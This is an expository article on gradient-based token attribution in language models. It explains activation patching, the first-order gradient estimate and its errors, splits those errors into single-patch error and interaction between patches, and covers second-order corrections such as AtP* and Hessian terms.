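# Gradient-Based Token Attribution When Patches Interact, and Recomputing It After Each Patch

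## Patches, gradients and the one-pass ranking of tokens

Token attribution finds which tokens in a language model's input, or which of the model's internal values at those tokens' positions, cause a given output. Researchers use it to find the words an answer depends on, trace how information moves through a network, and assign credit for a reward to individual words in a long solution. The direct method is to change one token or internal value, run the model again, and measure how much the output changes, which takes one run per candidate. Another method needs much less compute. It calculates a single gradient, the rates at which the output responds to very small changes in each internal value, and uses it to predict the results of all these experiments at once.

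### Tokens, activations and the metric

A token is the unit of text that a model reads, usually a word or a piece of one. Models divide text differently; Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026). The model converts each token into a vector, called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation, and the sequence of activations at one position is the residual stream there. Inside each layer, attention heads copy information only from earlier positions to later ones, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP) processes each position separately. After the last layer, an unembedding step converts the vector at a position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and scales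 them to sum to one, giving the probabilities of the next token.

A much-studied test case is how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, completes sentences that mention two people. The correct next word after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" is "Mary". If the second "John" is changed to "Mary", the correct next word is "John". The two prompts have the same grammar, are both 14 tokens long, and differ only in the tenth token.

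Attribution explains a single number, called the metric. For the name task, the metric is usually the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that the correct name's logit exceeded the wrong one's by 3.56 on average across 100,000 sentences of this type. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Subtracting the logits cancels out anything that raises both equally, such as the effect of the circuitry that detects that a name should come next.

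The logit difference is close to a linear function of the residual stream, and probabilities are not. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that a component adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting level. When metrics disagree, they trust the logit difference most, but they warn that it can rise just because a patch has lowered the wrong answer's logit. Token rankings can also differ considerably between metrics. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) ranks prompt tokens for the same output token under two metrics, its logit and its log-probability. The rank correlation was only 0.57, and on average the two rankings shared about three of their top five tokens.

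### Patching a token and patching an activation

A patch replaces a token, or an activation at a token position, with its value from another run of the model. The base run receives the replacement, and the source run supplies it. In activation patching, one runs the model on the source prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the base prompt with one activation overwritten by its saved value. The model recomputes everything downstream of the patch. One then records the metric and repeats the procedure for the next candidate.

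In *Attribution Patching* (2023), a write-up of work done at Anthropic, Nanda used the prompt with the second "Mary" as the base and the prompt with the second "John" as the source. The metric starts negative because the base prompt calls for "John", and a patch that carries the decisive information raises it towards the source run's positive value.

Patching the input token here means swapping one embedding at the bottom of the network. Since the prompts differ nowhere else, that one patch turns the base run into the source run completely. Patching an internal activation at the same position does less, because it replaces the vector at only one layer and doesn't change what attention heads in lower layers have already copied from that position to later ones. In Nanda's sweep over layers and positions, patching the tenth position in the early layers restores the answer "Mary". Around layers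 7 and 8, attention heads carry the information to the final position, and after that only a patch at the final position has much effect. Patching the nine positions before the swapped name has no effect at any layer, because tokens cannot attend to later positions and so the activations there are identical in both runs. The token "John" can therefore be decisive while the layer-10 activation at its position is almost irrelevant, so a finding about one does not carry over to the other.

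If two prompts differ in only one token, there is only one input token to rank. To rank many tokens, researchers need a replacement for each one. The replacements may come from a second prompt that differs in many places or from a neutral filler. The filler is often a padding or end-of-sequence token, so that the text stays the same length and the other tokens keep their positions.

The direction of the patch also matters, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not symmetric. Patching source activations into the base run tests whether they are sufficient to produce a behaviour, while patching base activations into the source run tests whether the activations they replace are necessary to keep it. Suppose an answer needs two activations, both at their source values. Patching only one of them into the base run doesn't produce the answer, but replacing either one in the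 source run with its base value destroys it.

### The function F(t) and the gradient score

A notation close to that of Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, covers all of these experiments. Number the candidates from 1 to $N$. Candidate $i$ has the value $a_i$ in the base run and $a'_i$ in the source run, so a full patch changes it by $\delta_i = a'_i - a_i$. Let $t = (t_1, \dots, t_N)$ be a list of fractions. Then $F(t)$ is the metric when every candidate $i$ receives the fraction $t_i$ of its change and the model recomputes the layers above. $F(0)$ is the base run. If $v_i$ is the list with a 1 in place $i$ and zeros elsewhere, the isolated effect of candidate $i$ is

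$$\Delta_i = F(v_i) - F(0).$$

Activation patching measures this quantity. For a set $S$ of candidates, let $v_S$ have a 1 in the place of every member of $S$ and 0 elsewhere. The joint effect of the set is $F(v_S) - F(0)$.

When a set spans several layers, a patch in a low layer alters the activations above it, so adding $\delta_i$ to a higher activation no longer brings it exactly to its source value. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, instead define the joint intervention as overwriting every member of the set with its source value. Adding and overwriting give the same result for candidates in the same layer, and so for any set of input tokens.

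The gradient score comes from following $F$ along one coordinate. Hold all other candidates at zero and let $t_i$ run from 0 to 1. Taylor's theorem expands the end value around the starting point:

$$F(v_i) = F(0) + \frac{\partial F}{\partial t_i}(0) + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial t_i^2}(0) + \dots$$

Dropping everything after the first derivative leaves the estimate

$$\Delta_i \approx g_i = \frac{\partial F}{\partial t_i}(0) = \nabla_{a_i} M \cdot \delta_i .$$

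Here $M$ is the metric as a function of the activation $a_i$, and the last step uses the chain rule, because the activation moves in the direction $\delta_i$ as $t_i$ grows. The score is the sum, over the activation's coordinates, of the metric's slope in each coordinate times the distance the patch moves that coordinate. For example, a coordinate with slope 0.2 that moves by 3 contributes 0.6. The estimate is exact if the metric changes linearly as the activation moves from the base value to the source value.

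The saving comes from backpropagation, the algorithm that trains neural networks. It starts from the metric and works back layer by layer, computing the derivative of the metric with respect to every activation. Attribution keeps these derivatives, which training discards once it has the ones for the weights. They are all taken at the same point, $F(0)$, so one backward pass serves every candidate. One forward pass on the source prompt gives the $a'_i$, one forward pass on the base prompt gives the $a_i$, and the backward pass on the base run gives the gradients. Computing the estimates from these values takes only multiplication and addition.

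Activation patching, by contrast, needs a forward pass for each candidate. The fourteen-token name prompt requires 168 patched runs across the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, which is manageable. But Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

When the candidates are input tokens and the replacements are fixed fillers, even the source run is unnecessary, because the new embedding comes straight from the model's vocabulary table. One forward and one backward pass are then enough. However, the straight line between the original and new embeddings is less natural. At $t_i = 0.5$ the model receives a blend of the two that corresponds to no token, and the gradient describes the model's behaviour only near the original embedding. Nanda expected the approximation to work badly on input embeddings for this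 reason.

### From flipped letters to attribution patching

The same estimate appeared earlier as a way of attacking text classifiers. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, wanted to find the single character whose replacement would most increase a classifier's error. They represented each character as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a 1 in the place of the character concerned, and estimated the effect of changing character $a$ to character $b$ as

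$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}},$$

where $J$ is the loss and $x^{(b)}$ the one-hot entry for $b$. An embedding table multiplies the one-hot vector by a matrix, so this difference equals the gradient at the embedding times the change from the embedding of $a$ to that of $b$. It is the gradient score with the loss as its metric. One backward pass ranks every possible replacement at every position. In one of the paper's examples, turning the last letter of "mood" into a "P" moved a news item from "World", at 57 percent confidence, to "Sci/Tech" at 95 percent.

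Kramár and colleagues also credit the expansion to Figurnov and colleagues (2016) and Molchanov and colleagues (2017), who used it to reduce computation in image-recognition networks. Nanda applied it to internal activations, with the difference between two matched prompts as the direction of change, and presented it as a fast substitute for activation patching, hence the name attribution patching. He recommended using it to generate hypotheses and then checking them with slower experiments. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) extended the scores from components to the connections between them, still with two forward passes and one backward pass.

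Reinforcement learning on mathematical reasoning often uses a process reward model, a second network that scores each step of a solution. A step may contain hundreds of tokens, and its score does not show how much each one contributed. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) defines a token's influence as the drop in reward when the padding token replaces it. Measuring this exactly for $N$ tokens would take $N$ forward passes through the reward model, so the paper uses the gradient score to get all $N$ estimates from one backward pass. It reverses the score's sign so that a positive value marks a token that raised the reward.

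Each token then receives the reward of its step plus a bonus or penalty proportional to its share of the total absolute influence. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding these token rewards to a standard training method raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 48.0 to 53.8. The gain is evidence that the influence estimates are useful overall, but not that each one is accurate. Wu and colleagues keep the full step reward as a baseline for every token because the scores can be noisy.

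### Which tokens singly, and which tokens together

One-shot ranking scores every candidate on the unpatched base run and takes the best $k$, without recalculating the scores as the patches go in. Ebrahimi and colleagues used this method to produce altered texts in bulk for training. They computed one gradient and applied the top-scoring flips all at once, changing up to 20 percent of the characters in a text. For their actual attacks, they used a slower search that took a new gradient after each flip.

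In a one-shot ranking, it is easy to mistake the $k$ tokens with the largest isolated effects $\Delta_i$ for the set $S$ of $k$ tokens with the largest joint effect $F(v_S) - F(0)$. The top $k$ tokens would be the best set if joint effects were always the sums of isolated effects. The gradient method assumes this additivity, since its first-order estimate for a set of same-layer patches is the sum of their scores. Nanda states that the method neglects interaction terms.

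In real models, the effects of patches can interact. Wang and colleagues knocked out the MLPs of GPT-2 small one at a time, replacing their outputs with averages, and the model still did well on the name task in every case except the first layer's MLP. When they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer together, the model could no longer do the task. A ranking by isolated effects would have put those eleven MLPs near the bottom, even though the model needed them as a group. The same reasoning applies when the candidates are tokens instead of layers.

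Mirzanejad (2026), in *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough*, shows that crude scores do not explain such failures in a closely related problem, choosing which $K$ earlier positions an attention head should keep when memory is short. The scores in this work are exact, since each is the measured change in the model's next-token distribution when one position alone is removed.

Suppose four positions have attention weights 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 and values 4, −2, 1 and 2.7. The head's output is the weighted average, 2.15. Deleting position 4 or position 1 does the most damage, so a ranking keeps those two. But the head rescales the remaining weights to sum to one, and without the −2 to offset the 4, the output rises to 3.07. Keeping positions 3 and 4 gives 2.21, close to the original, even though position 3 has the lowest score. The top-ranked pair distorts the prediction 133 times as much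 as the best pair, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

Mirzanejad then checked trained models by trying every set of four out of 24 positions. Some other set gave at least 10 percent less distortion than the top-ranked four in 55 of 60 cases for SmolLM2, 49 of 60 for Gemma and 60 of 60 for Qwen. Ten percent of a small distortion may matter little in practice, and keeping positions in one head is a different operation from replacing tokens in a prompt. Still, the example shows that a ranking can fail in a way that better estimates of isolated effects would not fix.

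The literature often fails to distinguish between estimating each token's isolated effect and finding the best set of $k$ tokens. *AtP* recommends checking the top-scoring candidates one by one with activation patching, which corrects wrong scores but doesn't find the best set. A common test of token scores, used in *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), zeroes the embeddings cumulatively, first in descending and then in ascending order of relevance, and compares how the probability of the target falls. Only the first removal in each sequence tests an isolated effect. Every later one tests a joint effect, so a method that estimates isolated effects perfectly could do worse than a less accurate one that happens to produce a better order. *DeltaTrace* (2026) masks all the source tokens together and divides the joint effect among them so that the shares add up to the total. A token's share need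 not equal its isolated effect, and the tokens with the $k$ largest shares need not form the best set of $k$.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) limit their error guarantee to components patched independently. They note that joint patches add cross terms between pairs of components, which a ranking of single components leaves out. Measuring joint effects directly is possible only for small problems. Mirzanejad could try all 10,626 ways to choose four positions from 24, but there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose ten tokens from a prompt of a thousand.

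## Two different errors, one from a single patch and one from patches acting together

Adding up gradient scores to predict the joint effect of several patches relies on two assumptions: the metric changes linearly as each patch is applied, and no patch changes the effect of another. Either assumption can fail while the other holds, and a method that corrects for one failure may not help with the other.

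### Splitting the error exactly

For a set $S$ of patches, adding and subtracting the isolated effects $\Delta_i$ divides the gap between the joint effect and the sum of the gradient scores into two parts:

$$F(v_S) - F(0) - \sum_{i \in S} g_i \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_{i \in S} (\Delta_i - g_i)}_{\text{single-patch errors}} \;+\; \underbrace{F(v_S) - F(0) - \sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i}_{\text{interaction}}$$

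The single-patch error $\Delta_i - g_i$, which Zhang and colleagues call the residual, is the effect of patch $i$ made alone minus the gradient's estimate of that effect. The interaction is the difference between the effect of the whole set of patches and the sum of their isolated effects. The equation is an identity, so it holds for patches of any size and requires only that the model have a gradient at the base run.

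For $n$ patches, $n$ patched runs give the isolated effects and one more gives the joint effect. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris suggest comparing the joint effect with the sum of the isolated effects, which takes little compute, to check for interactions between attention heads. If the two differ, some of the heads interact, though the comparison doesn't show which. If they agree, either there are no interactions or the interactions cancel out. MacLeod et al. add that attributing to one component at a time without measuring interactions assumes that the interactions are zero.

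*Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that may show both kinds of error. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 (3B) English words to translate into French, without examples, and used a modified gradient to find the 16 neurons whose interventions should most raise the correct answer's logit. They then tested a random sample of these neurons singly and in pairs. Some neurons lowered the logit when changed alone, despite their large positive scores, which is a single-patch error. For pairs of neurons in different layers, the logit peaked when the two interventions had different strengths, which the researchers read as an interaction. This is weaker evidence, because two neurons that don't interact could also have different best strengths.

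### The second-order formulas

Taylor's theorem relates both parts to the curvature of $F$. Let

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial t_i\, \partial t_j}(0)$$

be the second derivatives of the metric at the base run with respect to the fractions $t_i$ and $t_j$ of patches $i$ and $j$. Expanding $F$ to second order for the whole set gives

$$F(v_S) - F(0) \approx \sum_{i \in S} g_i + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i \in S} H_{ii} + \sum_{\substack{i<j \\ i,j \in S}} H_{ij}.$$

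Expanding it for one patch alone gives $\Delta_i \approx g_i + \frac{1}{2} H_{ii}$, because every term that involves another patch is zero. Matching these with the exact split gives

$$\text{single-patch errors} \approx \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i \in S} H_{ii}, \qquad \text{interaction} \approx \sum_{\substack{i<j \\ i,j \in S}} H_{ij}.$$

The diagonal term $H_{ii}$ is the rate at which the slope for patch $i$ changes as we apply patch $i$. If the slope starts at $g_i$ and changes at a constant rate, it ends at $g_i + H_{ii}$ and averages $g_i + \frac{1}{2} H_{ii}$, which is where the factor of $\frac{1}{2}$ comes from.

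The pair term $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the slope for patch $i$ changes as patch $j$ is applied. Once patch $j$ is fully applied, the slope for patch $i$ is shifted by $H_{ij}$ at every point as patch $i$ is applied, so the pair term has no factor of $\tfrac{1}{2}$. The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so $H_{ij} = H_{ji}$, and the sum counts each pair once.

These numbers depend on the patches as well as on the model. In terms of activations, $H_{ij}$ is the change $\delta_i$ times the metric's second derivatives with respect to $a_i$ and $a_j$, times the change $\delta_j$. Halving every change therefore halves the gradient scores but cuts each $H_{ij}$ to a quarter. Both errors are smaller relative to the scores when the patches are small, but replacing one word with another is rarely a small patch. For large patches, the curvature at the base run can estimate these errors poorly.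 The exact interaction of two patches is the mixed second derivative averaged over all combinations of how much of each patch is applied, from 0 to 1, while $H_{12}$ is its value at the base run, where both fractions are 0.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) apply the expansion to input tokens in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*. They show that for a masked set of tokens, the sum of gradient scores differs from the true change by exactly $\frac{1}{2} \Delta X^\top H \Delta X$. Here $\Delta X$ lists the changes in all the embeddings, and $H$ holds the second derivatives with respect to the embeddings at some point between the masked and original text. The diagonal blocks of $H$, one for each token, give the single-patch error, and the off-diagonal blocks give the interaction error.

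Research on pruning, the removal of weights from a trained network, has long distinguished diagonal from off-diagonal terms. Once training has converged, the gradient is close to zero, so the predicted damage from removing weights depends on the second-order terms. Optimal Brain Damage (LeCun and colleagues, 1989) keeps only the diagonal ones. As Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, this assumes that removing one weight does not change the effect of removing any other. Their method keeps the off-diagonal terms too and searches for weights whose removal effects cancel one another.

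### Two small cases

Two functions of two patches show each error without the other.

| | $F = 3t_1 + 3t_2 - 3t_1t_2$ | $F = t_1 + t_1^2 + t_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient scores | 3 and 3 | 1 and 1 |
| Predicted joint effect | 6 | 2 |
| Isolated effects | 3 and 3 | 2 and 1 |
| True joint effect | 3 | 3 |
| Sum of single-patch errors | 0 | 1 |
| Interaction | −3 | 0 |

In $F = 3t_1 + 3t_2 - 3t_1t_2$, the metric is linear in each patch alone, so both gradient scores are exact for single patches. Their sum predicts a joint effect of 6, but the true effect is 3. The patches are redundant because once either is applied, the slope for the other is $3 - 3 = 0$. The pair term $H_{12}$ accounts for the whole error of −3.

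In $F = t_1 + t_1^2 + t_2$, no term contains both $t_1$ and $t_2$, so each patch has the same effect whether or not the other is present. The error of 1 comes entirely from patch 1, whose slope grows from 1 to 3 as $t_1$ goes from 0 to 1. The error equals half the diagonal term $H_{11}$, which is 2.

An interaction can also reverse a patch's effect. MacLeod and colleagues mention exclusive or (XOR), the function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. It can be written as $F = t_1 + t_2 - 2t_1t_2$. Either patch raises $F$ by 1 when applied alone but lowers it by 1 when applied after the other, so their joint effect is 0.

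Patches that remove redundant information can be complementary rather than redundant. MacLeod and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises French. Replacing one word of a long French sentence with an English word barely changes the classifier's output, but replacing all of them changes it a great deal. The words are redundant as evidence of French, but the patches are complementary because their joint effect is far larger than the sum of their isolated effects.

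Swapping the base and source runs leaves the interaction in $3t_1 + 3t_2 - 3t_1t_2$ at −3, but the patches change from redundant to complementary. The reverse direction starts with both patches in place, where the metric is 3. Undoing either patch alone leaves the metric at 3, and undoing both lowers it to 0, so the isolated effects are both 0 and the joint effect is −3. The gradient scores in this direction are also 0, so a one-shot ranking would not show that either patch matters.

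### What exact isolated effects leave behind

Measuring each patch's isolated effect with its own forward pass reduces the single-patch errors to zero. The interaction is unchanged, because it is defined as the part of the joint effect that the isolated effects don't explain.

Adding one more candidate patch to each small case shows how each error affects a ranking. In $F = t_1 + t_1^2 + 1.5t_2$, the gradient scores are 1 and 1.5, so patch 2 ranks first. The isolated effects are 2 and 1.5, so measuring them corrects the order. In $F = 3t_1 + 3t_2 - 3t_1t_2 + 2t_3$, the gradient scores equal the isolated effects, which are 3, 3 and 2. If we select the top two patches by either measure, we get patches 1 and 2, whose joint effect is 3, although patches 1 and 3 have a joint effect of 5.

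Corrections that estimate the diagonal terms, such as the one by Zhang and Wang, also move the total toward the sum of the isolated effects rather than toward the joint effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that a set of components can have low error in its isolated effects and still be unfaithful when researchers intervene on the components together.

More accurate isolated effects can even worsen the prediction for a set. Consider

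$$F = t_1 + t_2 + (t_1 - t_2)^2.$$

Each gradient score is 1, so the predicted joint effect is 2, which is correct because the squared term vanishes when both patches are in place. But each patch alone has an effect of 2, so replacing the scores with exact measurements raises the prediction to 4. The single-patch errors add up to 2 and the interaction is −2, so they cancel in the gradient prediction. Exact measurements remove only the single-patch errors, which leaves the prediction too high by 2. Summed gradient scores can therefore match the joint effect even when the individual scores are wrong.

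### How the number of terms grows

To second order, $n$ patches have $n$ diagonal terms and $n(n-1)/2$ pair terms. Ten patches have 10 diagonal terms and 45 pair terms, and a thousand patches have 1,000 and 499,500.

Larger groups can interact as well. If $F = t_1t_2t_3$, every gradient score, isolated effect and pair interaction is zero, but the three patches together raise the metric by 1. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) isolates such effects with the Möbius transform, which takes the value for a group and removes everything that its smaller subgroups already account for. For two patches this gives

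$$F(v_1 + v_2) - F(v_1) - F(v_2) + F(0),$$

which takes four runs, one of them the base run. For three patches it takes eight. A set of $n$ patches contains $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$ triples and $2^n - n - 1$ groups of two or more, which is 1,013 groups for ten patches. The interaction of the set is the sum over all these groups, a decomposition that Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*.

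Whether the interaction outgrows the single-patch errors depends on the sizes and signs of the terms. If the diagonal terms average $d$ and the pair terms average $p$, the single-patch errors add up to about $nd/2$ and the interaction to about $n(n-1)p/2$, so the interaction is larger once $(n-1)|p|$ exceeds $|d|$. With 20 patches, the average pair term only has to exceed a nineteenth of the average diagonal term in size. But most pairs of tokens in a long prompt may have almost no influence on each other, which would make $p$ very small.

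Signs matter just as much. If all 190 pair terms among 20 patches have size $h$ and the same sign, they add up to $190h$. If the signs are random and independent, the typical total is about $h\sqrt{190}$, or $14h$. In general, the total grows with the square of the number of patches when the signs agree, but only in proportion to the number when they are random. Zhang and Wang measure cancellation among the diagonal terms by dividing the absolute value of the sum by the sum of the absolute values. This ratio is 1 when all the signs agree and 0 when the terms cancel completely, and it would also work for pair terms.

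Pair terms are most likely to share a sign when the patches are similar. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) study a parallel problem, estimating how removing a group of training examples would change a model's loss. For a group of near-duplicates, the sum of the individual estimates grows in proportion to the group's size, while the second-order term grows faster and offsets part of the predicted benefit. They call the whole second-order term the interaction term, but it also includes each example's own curvature, so it corresponds to the diagonal and pair terms together.

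Two similar items aren't necessarily redundant, because the sign of their interaction can depend on what else they have in common. Heo and colleagues show that, for a simple classifier, adding two similar examples with the same label brings diminishing returns, but adding two similar examples with different labels helps more than the sum of their separate effects.

Growth with the square of $n$ cannot continue for long when patches are redundant. Suppose that any one of $n$ patches is enough to raise the metric by 3 and that further patches add nothing:

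$$F = 3\left[1 - (1 - t_1)(1 - t_2)\cdots(1 - t_n)\right].$$

With two patches, this is the first small case. With ten, the gradient scores add up to 30 and the joint effect is 3, so the interaction is −27. Each of the 45 pair terms is −3, so they sum to −135, and the second-order formula predicts a joint effect of $30 - 135 = -105$. This is much further from the actual effect than the gradient prediction of 30. Terms for triples and larger groups make up the difference. Pair terms can thus identify which patches overlap even when their sum is useless for predicting the joint effect of a large set.

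### Adding a shift or setting a value

The joint effect of patches in several layers also depends on whether one adds the fixed change $\delta_i$ to each activation or sets the activation to its source value $a'_i$. Research on causation makes the same distinction between a shift intervention, which keeps a variable's equation and adds a term, and a do-intervention, which replaces the equation with a chosen value (*Causal Structure Learning*, 2017). In a causal graph, setting a value removes all the arrows into the variable (*Matching a Desired Causal State via Shift Interventions*, 2021), while a shift leaves them in place.

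The function $F$ uses shifts, as do Ernst and colleagues, who add to a model's activations to steer it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues set values, as activation patching normally does. The choice makes no difference for a patch made alone, because nothing earlier in the network has changed, but the two conventions give different results when one patched activation feeds another.

Ernst and colleagues illustrate interactions with a short chain. The network copies an input $x$ to an activation $a_1$, copies $a_1$ to $a_2$ and $a_3$, and outputs the product $a_2a_3$. Shifting $a_1$ by $\delta_1$ and $a_2$ by $\delta_2$ together has an effect that exceeds the sum of their separate effects by $\delta_1\delta_2$. To compare this with setting the activations' values, let $x$ be 1 in the base run and 2 in the source run, so that $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ both equal 1.

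| Run | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | Output | Change from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Patch $a_1$ alone | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Patch $a_2$ alone | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Patch both by adding shifts | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Patch both by setting values | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The isolated effects add up to 4. If the patches shift the activations, their joint effect is 5, so the interaction is +1 and the patches are complementary. If they set the activations to their source values, the joint effect is 3, so the interaction is −1 and the same patches are redundant. The patch to $a_1$ already raises $a_2$ to its source value of 2, so setting $a_2$ to 2 changes nothing. Adding 1 to $a_2$ counts the same change twice and raises it to 3, a value that occurs in neither run.

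The exact split of the error holds under both conventions, because it uses only measured effects and gradient scores. The second-order formulas need more care. With shifts, the output of the chain is

$$F = (1 + t_1 + t_2)(1 + t_1) = 1 + 2t_1 + t_2 + t_1^2 + t_1t_2,$$

and the interaction of +1 is the pair term $H_{12}$. To treat set values in the same way, let $t_2$ be the fraction of the distance that $a_2$ moves from its current value to its source value. The output then becomes

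$$G = 1 + 2t_1 + t_2 + t_1^2 - t_1^2t_2.$$

Its gradient scores are the same, 2 and 1, but its pair term at the base run is 0. The interaction of −1 comes from the third-order term $-t_1^2t_2$, which does not contribute to second derivatives at the base run. With set values, the gradient scores happen to predict the joint effect correctly because the single-patch error of +1 cancels the interaction of −1. With shifts, both errors are +1, so the predicted joint effect is 3 and the true effect is 5.

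Anyone who patches activations in several layers therefore has to state the convention before calling a pair redundant or complementary. The problem doesn't arise for input tokens, because no embedding feeds into another. A set of token patches has the same joint effect under either convention, and the second derivatives of $F$ describe it.

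## How wrong the estimate is for a single patch, and how that is corrected

The size of the single-patch error, $\Delta_i - g_i$, depends heavily on what researchers patch. Some methods for correcting it need more compute than measuring the isolated effect.

### Early comparisons with measured effects

In an early check, Syed and colleagues used a small four-layer model that completes Python docstrings. For each connection between components, they compared the gradient score with the change in the metric when they patched that connection. The scores explained only 27 percent of the variance ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531. They took the slope to mean that the gradient overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

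The two numbers together support the weaker conclusion that the scores are noisy but not twice too large overall. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation here is $\sqrt{0.27} \approx 0.52$, close to the slope, so the scores and the measured effects must have almost the same spread.

For some connections the overestimate is real. When Syed and colleagues gradually applied the patches with the most inflated scores, the metric followed a concave curve, steep near the base run and flatter later. The tangent at the start of such a curve overshoots its end. In the second-order formula, this means $H_{ii}$ is negative.

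The choice of metric can also make the gradient useless. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the patched and unpatched outputs is never negative and is zero at the base run, so the base run is a minimum. The gradient there is zero, and every candidate gets a score of zero whatever its isolated effect. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using task-specific metrics such as the logit difference.

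### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

Researchers can find false positives by measuring the effects of the top-scoring candidates. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also do this in *Weight Patching*, where they patch weights instead of activations. False negatives, candidates with a large isolated effect and a small score, are harder to find because they rank low. Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes of false negatives in Pythia models and proposed a fix for each. They call the gradient method with both fixes AtP*.

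One cause of error is saturated attention. An attention head scores each earlier position by taking the dot product of a query vector and a key vector, and a softmax turns these scores into attention weights. When only one key changes, the weight on its position follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat where the weight is close to 0 or 1. Suppose a patch lowers the input to this curve from 5 to −5. The weight falls from 0.993 to 0.007, a change of about −0.99. The slope at the starting point is 0.0066, so the gradient estimate of the change is −0.066, about fifteen times too small.

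The correction recomputes the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, then multiplies their change by the metric's gradient with respect to the weights. The linear approximation then applies only to the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −9.9, an error of 10 percent, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

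To address cancellation, Kramár and colleagues propose GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, recomputes the scores, and averages their absolute values over all the layers. This takes an extra backward pass for each layer. The average helps find important candidates, but it is never negative, so it does not estimate the signed effect. Among the three largest neuron false negatives that GradDrop corrected, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so its score must have been too low for some other reason, perhaps cancellation between indirect paths.

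Kramár and colleagues also put an upper bound on the effects that a ranking may have missed. They patch random subsets of candidates and compare the average effect of the subsets that contain a given candidate with that of the subsets that don't. The difference is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's effect only if the patches do not interact.

AtP* brought modest gains in later comparisons. On Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang report that it lowered the error from 4.4 to 2.9 percent for attention heads and from 35.2 to 33.8 percent for neuron inputs. GIM, which changes how the gradient passes through the softmax, reached 2.6 percent for heads but did worse than the plain gradient on 12 of 13 tasks in a broader comparison. However, Zhang and Wang wrote their own version of AtP*, and their description of GradDrop differs from the layer-by-layer procedure. They also patched the outputs of heads,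 whereas AtP*'s attention fix is for queries and keys.

### Curvature in the component and curvature downstream

Zhang and Wang argue that such fixes miss the main source of error, which is the response of the network after the patched component. For a neuron with input $z$ and activation function $f$, a local correction would use the curvature $f''(z)$. They found that the curvature of the metric, $d^2M/dz^2$, was 2 to 66 times larger across three model families. The correlation between the two was 0.04, and correcting the scores with $f''(z)$ produced errors above 750 percent.

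The comparison is less decisive than it looks. If $m(y)$ is the metric as a function of the neuron's output $y = f(z)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = m''(y)\,f'(z)^2 + m'(y)\,f''(z).$$

The term with $m''$ comes from the curvature of the downstream network. The term with $f''$ is the neuron's own curvature multiplied by $m'(y)$, the metric's sensitivity to the neuron's output, which can vary in size and sign. Because $f''(z)$ alone omits this sensitivity, it could correlate poorly with the total even if the neuron's own curvature caused most of the error.

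Other measurements by Zhang and Wang allow a better test. Setting a neuron's input to its source value also sets its output to its source value, so patching either one alone has the same effect. Any difference between the errors in their gradient scores must therefore come from the activation function. The median error was 35.2 percent for neuron inputs and 4.3 percent for neuron outputs in Pythia-410M, and 35.4 and 6.2 percent in Pythia-2.8B. The activation function thus seems to cause most of the error in scores for neuron inputs, and scoring the output avoids that error. Kramár and colleagues score neurons at their outputs for this reason.

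The claim about downstream curvature fits attention-head outputs and residual-stream activations better. These patches come after the component's own computation, so any curvature must be downstream.

### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang propose correcting the gradient score by adding half the diagonal term, $\tfrac{1}{2}H_{ii}$. A Hessian-vector product gives $H_{ii}$ without forming the full matrix of second derivatives. One backward pass computes the gradient and records how it was computed. The dot product of this gradient with the change $\delta_i$ is a single number, which a second backward pass differentiates with respect to the activation. The dot product of the result with $\delta_i$ is $H_{ii}$.

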